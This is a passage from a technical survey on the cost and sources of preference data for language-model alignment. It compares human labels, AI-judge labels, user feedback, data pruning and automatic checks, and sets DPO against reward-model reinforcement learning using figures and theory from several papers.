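| Skywork | 71.9 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.2 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

The selected tenth of the data beat the random tenth in every comparison. But with DPO, the random tenth scored at most 1.3 points below the full dataset, and on Skywork it scored higher. Most of the saving therefore came from using less data, and any project could have made that part of the saving by buying fewer labels.

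Oddly, the rule keeps the pairs with the lowest values even when those values are negative, meaning that the scoring model scores the rejected response higher. If the model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the rule will keep only pairs where the model and the label disagree. Ranking pairs by absolute value instead would turn the method into ordinary uncertainty sampling, which a team could use before paying for labels.

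Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They estimated how much each training pair would improve a model's performance on validation pairs, then continued training on the low, middle and high thirds separately. The middle third worked best. The low third made performance worse, and the high third helped at first but led to overfitting.

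The exact calculation took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model, so the researchers developed a five-minute approximation. It keeps pairs with middling values on two measures: the implicit reward gap, and the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on the validation pairs. On UltraFeedback, it kept 52% to 64% of the training data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58%, in relative terms, over using all of it. For DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the average win rate across four benchmarks rose from 77.8% to 86.6%, compared with 75.0% for a random subset of the same size.

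Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, which are among those that Zhang and colleagues discard. Qi and colleagues also use one model to choose data for others, but Zhang and colleagues find that pairs that help one model can harm another. A team that prunes its data should therefore keep a copy of the full dataset, because the discarded pairs may help its next model.

Neither method reduces the cost of labelling, because both need to know which response people chose. A project that prunes 50,000 general comparisons to 5,000 still has to pay about $422,000 to label all 50,000. Pruning can also save very little compute. Each of Han and colleagues' DPO runs on Anthropic's data took about an hour on four GPUs, which costs roughly $12 at $3 per GPU-hour. For a project that pays people to label, the main reason to prune is to get a better model.

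## Replacing human labels with AI labels, user feedback and automatic checks

Careful selection still leaves pairs for paid annotators to judge. A project can cut its bill much further by getting labels from other sources. A language model can judge the pairs, users can choose between two answers as they work, and developers know the winner of some pairs in advance. Each source can replace only some of a paid annotator's judgements.

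### How a model judges a pair

An *AI label* is a preference label given by a model instead of a person. The model, called the *judge*, works from a written prompt. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) includes two of its judge prompts. Each contains a description of the task, the criteria for a good response, and the two responses, and developers can add a few worked examples. The judge has to give a short reason and then pick a winner, even if the responses seem equal. The prompt for summaries of Reddit posts lists its criteria in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style.

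Developers can also write general principles and have a model apply them to every prompt. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which introduced the term *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF). The model supplied only the harmlessness labels, while people still supplied those for helpfulness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

The wording of the AI judge's prompt affects the final policy. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) trained one policy on labels from a basic prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked the judge to reason first. The second policy won 55% to 59% of the comparisons between them.

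Judges can also favour a response because of its position, so developers usually ask twice, with the order swapped. If a judge picks response A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, the average of 70% is a fairer estimate of how strongly the judge prefers A. Asking many times also reduces random variation. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judge each pair 32 times, with the responses in random order, and kept the majority choice. On average, 92% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness pairs and 88% for pairs of summaries.

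Like agreement between people, consistency doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always picks the longer response will give it all 32 votes.

An AI judge can also be too consistent to stand in for human annotators. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates crowdworkers so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but its labels varied too little to reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human labels. To reproduce it, the team created 13 simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of their labels at random.

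### What an AI label costs

In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that labeling a pair of Reddit summaries cost 6 cents with AI and 67 cents with a human. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge. That year, Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated labels, which they estimated was a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

The newest estimate, from November 2026, is that an AI-labeled helpfulness pair costs about one cent and an AI-labeled pair of summaries about two cents. This covers writing the prompt and both responses and all 32 votes, so a single vote costs well under a tenth of a cent. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a human label costs $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples.

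| Estimate | AI label | Human label | Human price divided by AI price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) | $0.06 | $0.67 | 11 |
| Dubois and colleagues (2023) | $0.006 | About $0.30 | 50 |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2026), helpfulness | $0.010 | $1.30 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2026), summaries | $0.019 | $1.30 | 67 |

The prices for human labels cover little more than annotators' pay. At the general project's $8.44 per usable comparison, a human-labelled helpfulness pair costs more than 800 times as much as an AI-labelled one.

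#### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues also compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the chosen responses, then ran DPO on the pairs. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

Synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget the researchers tried for both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results levelled off. Data from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 made little difference until the researchers spent $13,000 on 10,000 examples, when two of the three models beat their best results with synthetic data. On summaries, human data never caught up. Llama 3.1 8B won 59% of its comparisons when trained on $13,000 of human data and 72% when trained on synthetic data costing no more than $1,000.

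The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people or AI models label better than it seems. The human datasets contain responses from other models, some dating from 2022 or earlier, and fine-tuning trained the new models to imitate those responses, while the synthetic responses came from a newer model. An AI judge also scored the results, although two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it 66% to 78% of the time. A cleaner test would have people and an AI judge label the same pairs.

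Simply mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. For helpfulness, even spending 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data produced a mixture with more synthetic examples than human ones. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also reports slightly worse results from mixed labels than from human labels alone. Projects that have gained from both sources used people and models for different tasks.

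### Skywork-Reward-V2

The 26 million comparisons mentioned earlier come from such a project. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs had prompts or responses written by models, and the existing labels were unreliable. In an early test, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs gave almost no improvement. The team wanted to find the good pairs and correct the bad ones without having people read them all.

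#### The two stages

The first stage combines human and AI labels. The team ran it eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what the user would want, and how to judge it.
2. People label a small share of the pairs with the help of these notes. They may use search engines and language models, and must use a search engine to check facts, but the final decision is theirs. The team calls these labels *gold*.
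3. Developers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, called *silver*, and test it on the gold pairs.
4. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, they fetch up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A pair that it gets right with 60% confidence brings in up to four, and one at 90% brings in one.
5. A group of language models labels the fetched pairs. Each prompt includes similar gold pairs, so the judges can see how people decided comparable cases. The new labels join the silver set for the next round.

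The second stage uses no human labour. The reward model from the first stage checks the recorded label on each remaining pair. If it gives the recorded winner more than a 50% chance of being better, the pair stays. Otherwise, the language models decide. The team also trained a second reward model on gold labels alone, and kept pairs whose labels agreed with that model and with either the first reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without needing a new label.

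The two stages cut the 40 million pairs to 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the remaining pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Most labels in such benchmarks come from models or automatic checks, so the team also ran a test with human labels. The new reward model agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the new model averaged 40.9 on four benchmarks, compared with 34.4 with the better of two older reward models.

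Many discarded pairs were useful once their labels were reversed. Adding these relabeled pairs raised the reward model's average to 88.6. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals.

#### How much the people contributed

In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with filtering without the examples.

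It would be easy to conclude that people label much better than models, but a separate test shows that the annotators' tools mattered a great deal:

| How people labelled | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, before new labels | 71.0 | – |
| With only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With the models' notes on each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| With the full protocol, including search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

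The three groups of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on these subsets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points. So the 0.4-point gain from unaided people is as uncertain as the 0.1-point gain from unaided models. Most of the benefit came from people who could look things up and consult a model.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often each method agreed with the gold labels:

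| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The gold labels came from people who used language models, so this comparison favours methods that combine the two. It can't show that the combined method is closer to the truth than careful people working alone. The gap between people and models is 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones, which still suggests that models were weakest where the answer depended on taste.

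A longer test gave a similar result. After eight rounds, filtering without human guidance averaged 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the full method. With reversed labels included, the scores were 74.5 and 83.0.

These results may understate what AI judges can do. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models on everything. All the judges combined, including stronger ones added late in the project, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model.

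#### The human labour and the budget

Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 labels in total. Elsewhere they write that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The two statements don't strictly conflict, but anyone planning to copy the method needs to know which number is closer to the actual count, since 500,000 labels would take more than three years at 3,000 a week.

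The paper puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, or at most about $82,000 for 117,000 labels and $350,000 for 500,000. That price looks too low for most projects, because some annotations took five minutes, and 70 cents for five minutes is $8.40 an hour. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay.

The paper's budgeting example has a clearer mistake. It compares two ways to spend $50,000. The first buys 100,000 gold labels at 50 cents each. The second buys 50,000 gold labels for $25,000 and uses the other $25,000 for 500,000 silver labels at 5 cents each, plus several million second-stage pairs at 1 cent each. But the silver labels alone cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for the second stage. The budget could instead cover, for example, 50,000 gold labels, 200,000 silver labels and 1.5 million second-stage pairs.

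### Sending only some pairs to people

Skywork's annotators prioritized objective pairs and skipped those they couldn't decide. Another approach is to send people the pairs where their judgement should matter most.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method that learns from data which pairs people should label and which an AI should. The researchers first collected MultiPref, a dataset of roughly 10,000 pairs, each labeled by both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the human and GPT-4 labels and recorded each model's RewardBench score. They then fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from features of the pairs given to people, such as prompt length and the similarity of the responses. This let them compare many mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score.

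On MultiPref, a mix of AI labels and about 37% human labels beat the fully human dataset. Human labels helped most when the prompt raised moderate safety concerns or made a moderately complex request. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a human label, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for models.

The team had to collect human labels for all of MultiPref before it could learn the rule, so the method saves labeling only when someone applies the rule to new data. The method also optimizes directly for a RewardBench score, which is a poor guide to how the final policy will perform. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that the experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, but not DPO or reinforcement learning.

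Xu and colleagues look for the AI judge's mistakes instead. They have GPT-4o label every pair, train a reward model on those labels, and rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. Agreement suggests that the label is right. Where the reward model strongly prefers the response GPT-4o rejected, the method reverses the label automatically. People judge the doubtful pairs ranked just above those. In the next round, the reward model trains on the trusted pairs plus four copies of each human-labelled pair, so that the trusted pairs don't outweigh the human corrections.

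The method was applied to a random quarter of the data, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labelled the full dataset. The table shows how often policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the starting model, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Who supplied the labels | Anthropic's data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
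| GPT-4o, with people labelling a few random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People labelled 6% of Anthropic's data and 7% of the summaries. At general-project rates, labelling 6% of Anthropic's 161,000 pairs instead of all of them would reduce the bill from about $1.36 million to $82,000.

Xu and colleagues used the labels already in the datasets instead of hiring annotators, according to the paper's appendix. They first trained a reward model on those labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in the summaries. The corrected labels trained better policies than the originals, so many of the changes were probably right. But the changes also made the "human" labels much easier for another reward model to predict. The method reached 89.6%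 accuracy on Anthropic's data, far above the roughly 72% that Bai and colleagues reported. A project with ordinary annotators would therefore probably need human labels for more than 6% of its data.

### Labels from users

Users can judge answers to their own requests without being paid. Lambert describes how ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses so they can choose the better one, while other products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response rather than comparing two, but some training methods can use these ratings directly.

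Many users click without reading, and a company can't easily check for this by inserting gold questions into a private conversation or asking someone to judge the same answer twice. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose taking the two responses from different models, one of which is known to be better on average. Careful users should choose the better model's response more often than not, while careless users will choose it about half the time.

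Suppose careful users prefer model A in a share $\mu$ of comparisons. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, between 0 and 1, then chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big).$$

If $\mu$ is 70% and a user picks model A 60% of the time, their attentiveness is 0.5. The company can drop users who score too low, but it needs an independent estimate of $\mu$, because a fully attentive user with $\mu=60\%$ picks model A as often as a user with attentiveness 0.2 and $\mu=100\%$. To get one, Cai and Li suggest having staff label a few dozen pairs.

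The estimate for a single user is imprecise. After 100 choices, the standard error in this example is about 0.25, so the method suits a product with regular users better than a public voting site where most people vote once or twice. The method also cannot distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. Someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's shorter answers will look inattentive, even though the company may need to know about that preference.

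User labels are good evidence of what people enjoy using but weaker evidence of whether an answer is correct, since people often ask about things they don't know.

### Pairs with a known winner

#### A stronger model against a weaker one

Some methods don't judge the responses at all. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answer each prompt, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Both models were smaller than the policy the researchers wanted to improve, which had 8 billion parameters.

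The policy's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, though much stronger models wrote those responses and the GPT-4o labelling cost about $10,000. When GPT-4o judged the small models' pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels did no better than training on the size rule's labels.

A simpler experiment shows why weak examples can help. A small Llama model normally wrote about six bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, because the model learned from the difference within each pair to use more headings, and the data set no upper limit.

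Geng and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which the student and both teachers are linear classifiers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, with 1 being perfect. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student is very likely to improve if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,s.$$

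The left side is the useful signal. On the right, $s$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers points in the direction of the student's errors. If the student is at 0.8 and the teachers are at 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.072, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction, so $s$ is usually small. It could be larger if, for example, the student is already too wordy and the better teacher is wordier than the worse one.

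The method also has practical limits. Pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the policy worse, possibly because DPO lowered the probability of both responses when both were better than what the policy could write. Pairs of this kind also make poor training data for reward models, as Melikidze and colleagues found using a large Qwen model and a tiny one. And model size doesn't indicate which response better fits a preference that both models ignore, such as a company's rule about when to refuse.

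#### Checks and rubrics

For some tasks, a program can identify the preferred response. In mathematics, a correct final answer can be labeled as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert gives another example, a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer generates one poem with that instruction and another without it, then stores both under the full request, with the first labeled as chosen because it follows the rule. Such labels cost almost nothing and don't depend on anyone's taste, but they cover only what the program tests, so a correct answer is still chosen even if its explanation is baffling.

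A model can use an expert's rubric to check tasks that a program can't. Liu and colleagues compared their Skywork reward models with LMUnit, which scores responses against written criteria, on RewardBench 2. LMUnit's best version scored higher than the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on factual accuracy (87.2 to 84.6) but much lower on following precise instructions (54.4 to 66.2). Developers can often write a program to check precise instructions, so a project may want to use both programs and rubrics. Someone who knows the subject still has to write the rubric, and the model applying it can misread a criterion.

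### Which judgements each source can replace

| Source | Can take over | Still needs people for |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Everyday requests and many questions with a checkable answer | Contested values and the tastes of a particular group |
| AI judge with human examples | Large numbers of cases similar to the examples | The examples and new kinds of case |
| Ordinary users | What users like in answers to their own requests | Facts that users can't check |
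| Stronger model against weaker | General ability, when training with DPO | Preferences that model size doesn't reflect |
| Automatic checks | Final answers, working code and explicit constraints | Tone, clarity and anything without a test |
| Rubrics | Repeated grading of a task that an expert has analysed | The criteria and faults that nobody listed |

Individual taste is especially hard to predict automatically. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model correctly predicted individual buyers' choices in an experiment 61.6% of the time and beat guessing for 79% of the buyers. The researchers considered the predictions useful for early diagnosis but too inaccurate to replace people.

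### Inherited bias and hidden human work

An AI judge may reward length or confident language, and Manning's summary of Lambert's book also lists a preference for the judge's own writing. A policy trained on the judge's labels can pick up these biases. For this reason, Xu and colleagues used a Claude model to evaluate policies trained on GPT-4o's labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

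A small calculation shows what that means for a budget. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer bullet points to paragraphs. If the judge's answer is off by $b$, asking it a million times won't help. The error of a human survey keeps shrinking, and with opinion split about evenly it matches the judge's once the number of people reaches

$$n=\frac{0.25}{b^2}.$$

Matching an AI judge that is 5 percentage points off on one question takes 100 people, while matching one that is 1 point off takes 2,500. A reward model has to learn the answers to thousands of such questions, so human data may overtake AI labels only at a much larger scale. This fits the helpfulness results of Banerjee and colleagues, where synthetic data levelled off early and human data caught up with two of the three models after far more spending.

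Human annotators are biased too, and they also favour long answers, but rewriting an AI judge's prompt is easier than retraining a workforce. A team can test a judge on thousands of altered pairs in an afternoon. This works for biases that someone has thought to test for, but to find the others, the team needs human labels to compare with the judge's. An audit of 1,000 human comparisons costs about $8,400 at general-project rates and measures agreement to within about 1.6 points, so even a project that uses AI labels for everything else can usually afford one.

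The price of an AI label also leaves out earlier human work. The one-cent estimate covers computation but none of the human feedback that may have helped to train the judge. Delta learning may also depend on such feedback, since developers had already tuned both small Qwen models to follow instructions. A single project can reasonably ignore this cost because somebody else has paid it, but if developers across the field stop collecting human judgements, their AI judges will keep reflecting the preferences of an earlier group of annotators.

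Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. That seems right for most small projects, provided they pay for the audit.

### What the leading laboratories disclose

The largest developers say little about their mix of human and AI preference data, and Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the same book, says that academic work finds the two comparable, but that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This suggests that AI labels have not made human data worthless, though the laboratories may also value it for evaluation.

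Some developers have described using models to supervise training. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of *distillation*, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. The coding company Cursor had a model review its own attempts against a list of common bugs while training Composer 2.5. These accounts show that AI feedback is now a large part of training, but they don't include how many human comparisons were used to train the teachers.

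## Choosing between reward-model reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation

Both methods train on the same comparisons, so a team can buy labels before choosing between them. A first DPO run is cheap, and the same data can train a reward model afterwards. The team still has to decide early how much money to hold back for labelling newer responses, and whether to build the systems for reinforcement learning at all.

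### Labels, computing costs and drift

A reward model can be valuable because it can score answers to unlabelled prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that solved 46% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scoring the answers, raised this to 62% without any preference labels for those prompts. The benefit was narrow, and adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general set lowered the average over 11 benchmarks from 62.8 to 62.4.

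DPO needs the policy and the reference policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists computing the reference policy's probabilities in advance as a way to save memory. PPO also needs the reward model and usually a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. PPO has to generate new responses throughout training, which is usually the slow part.

Ivison and colleagues call PPO's extra cost significant but didn't measure it. Figures from earlier sections give a rough idea. A small DPO run cost about $12, while the reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter summariser in 2020 cost about $23,000. The two runs are too different for a fair ratio. At the prices of preference data, $23,000 would buy only 2,700 general comparisons or 109 expert ones. Spending that much on reinforcement learning would add about 1% to the cost of 10,000 expert comparisons,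 which is $2.1 million, but would nearly double the cost of 3,000 general ones.

Both methods become less reliable as the policy moves away from the data, as earlier sections explained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that the data never cover. This can't hold exactly for a real network, because its responses share parameters. The earlier bold-headings experiment is a counterexample, though it gives little reason to think DPO extrapolates well.

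Drift can also raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another. When Ivison and colleagues kept training with PPO, scores continued to improve on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, but fell on GSM8K and a test of following exact instructions.

### When the two methods agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods give the same policy under ideal conditions. The conditions are that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same reward functions, that the policy can represent the optimum, and that training finds the best fit at each stage.

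1. The reward model is the reward function that makes the labels most probable.
2. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for that reward. This policy's implicit reward equals the learned reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.
3. The constant cancels in every comparison, so the policy explains the labels exactly as well as the reward model does. DPO searches the same set of functions for the same maximum, and finds the same policy.

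This holds regardless of how many labels there are or which responses they cover. It also makes the success of reward models puzzling. A reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Using it to score new responses doesn't add any either.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, ask how many comparisons each method needs. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, apart from normalisation. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from each method's objective is

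$$\text{reward-model RL: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

The second expression depends on $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. If $\beta$ is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's shortfall becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison depends on the number of features. If the policy and the reward need the same number, the methods improve at the same rate. If the policy needs four times as many as the reward, DPO needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same shortfall. But with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 and 1,000 features on each side, DPO has the smaller bound beyond 100,000 comparisons.

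Nika and colleagues also consider the case where no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward. Reward-model RL then has an error that more data can't remove. Lowering $\beta$ can shrink the corresponding error in DPO, but DPO then needs more comparisons to keep the other part of its error small.

### Adequate and inadequate models

Shi and colleagues extend this to models of any form. They first assume unlimited comparisons, so the only obstacle is what the models can represent.

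| | Policy model can represent the best policy | Policy model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Both methods reach the best policy | Reward-model RL is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Reward model cannot** | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

If only the policy model is too limited, reinforcement learning still optimises the true reward, so it finds the best policy the model can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the preference labels, which may not be the best policy. Training DPO on fresh responses doesn't always fix this. If only the reward model is too limited, reinforcement learning optimises the wrong reward, while DPO avoids the problem because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

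When both the reward model and the policy are inadequate, the result depends on whether the learned reward or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the true reward. If the two models can represent the same set of rewards, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, probably because the reward model was more restricted than the policy.

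To choose between the two methods, a team can train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same labels, then check whether the reward model or the policy's implicit reward ranks held-out comparisons more accurately. If the reward model is clearly better, especially on responses from the current policy, reinforcement learning could benefit from using it.

### The sparse-reward result

Even when both models are adequate, one may need more data than the other. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a model writes two tokens, $a$ and then $b$. The first token affects the reward through only $k$ of its $d$ features.

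The policy has to choose $a$ before it writes $b$, so it needs to know what each choice of $a$ makes possible. For the best policy, the value of a first token is

$$v(a)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\Big[e^{r(a,b)/\beta}\Big].$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and one first token leads to two continuations, equally likely under the reference policy, with total rewards of 0 and 2. The value of that token is $\log\frac{1+e^2}{2}$, or about 1.43. Another first token always leads to a reward of 1.2. The best policy shifts probability towards the first token, although its average reward is only 1. A reward model has to learn only the three rewards. DPO also has to learn the value 1.43, which depends on both the rewards and the reference policy's probabilities. DPO's target can therefore depend on all $d$ features even when the reward depends on very few.

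Estimating $d$ unknown weights from $n$ comparisons leaves an error of at least order $d/n$, where the error is the average squared difference between true and estimated reward gaps on the pairs in the data. Reward learning can use the fact that only $k$ of the weights matter to reduce this to order $(k\log d)/n$. The logarithmic factor comes from having to find out which weights those are. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, and ignoring constants, DPO's error is $1{,}000/n$ and reward learning's is about $69/n$. DPO would therefore need more than 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error.

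The factor of 14 is unsuitable for budgeting. Shi and colleagues prove the lower bound for DPO only when $n$ is of order $d^2$ or more, which here means about a million comparisons. The $69/n$ figure also assumes a method that strictly limits the number of non-zero weights, and an exhaustive search for the best ten of 1,000 features would require testing about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets.

The paper also analyses a computationally efficient method, but its guarantee is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At a million comparisons that is 0.0083, while the guarantee for DPO is 0.001. The efficient method may do better than its guarantee, but the theory doesn't prove that it beats DPO in the range where DPO's lower bound applies.

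Real rewards may also be less sparse than the one in the example. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that a fine-tuned reward model uses 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would cut the advantage from 14-fold to between 1.9-fold and 3.4-fold. Real networks also learn their own features, generate hundreds of tokens, and usually train without either of these special methods.

Some experimental evidence supports the direction of the result. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the data became scarcer, the reward model ranked responses better than the DPO model did, for both overall quality and safety. The experiment tested only ranking, on a small, old model, but these label counts are realistic for an expert project.

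### Why reward models help in practice

Swamy and colleagues tested for a performance gap between online and offline DPO, which their own theorem rules out. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting checkpoint and human labels for the reward model and the DPO policy. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions used the same loss and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

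The online version won by 10 to 12 percentage points at every amount of human data tested, with GPT-4o as the judge. Running it after ordinary DPO also improved the policy without new human labels. The gains didn't come simply from more training, since an extra pass of ordinary DPO didn't close the gap and nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely changed its results.

Their explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. The available labels may be enough to learn a simple rule for scoring summaries, but not the full set of token choices that produces good ones. Reinforcement learning then uses that rule and further computation to find those choices. Consistent with this, a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the size of the policy.

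If the explanation is right, the gap should disappear where writing is no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, online training gained at most about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary. Neither test is decisive, because two-word summaries leave little room for improvement and a reward model can't learn to measure overlap with a text it isn't given. The results still suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a reward model is more likely to be worth its cost for long answers than for short labels or one-line replies.

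### The same labels in both methods

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison of DPO and PPO. They trained Tülu 2 separately with each method on the same five datasets, using at most 60,908 preference pairs from each dataset. The starting model averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks.

| Training data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange votes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
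| Anthropic's human comparisons | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The average includes tests of factual knowledge, which preference training hardly changes. On AlpacaEval 2, PPO led by 3.4 points.

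The choice of data made far more difference. Across 14 datasets used for DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the lowest was well below the starting model's. Dataset size was a poor predictor of the score. Training on the 9,270 comparisons in the first HelpSteer dataset gave 58.0, and training on Anthropic's 158,530 gave 58.1.

Better reward models helped PPO less than expected from their test scores. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of gains in mathematics. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on four times as many comparisons raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

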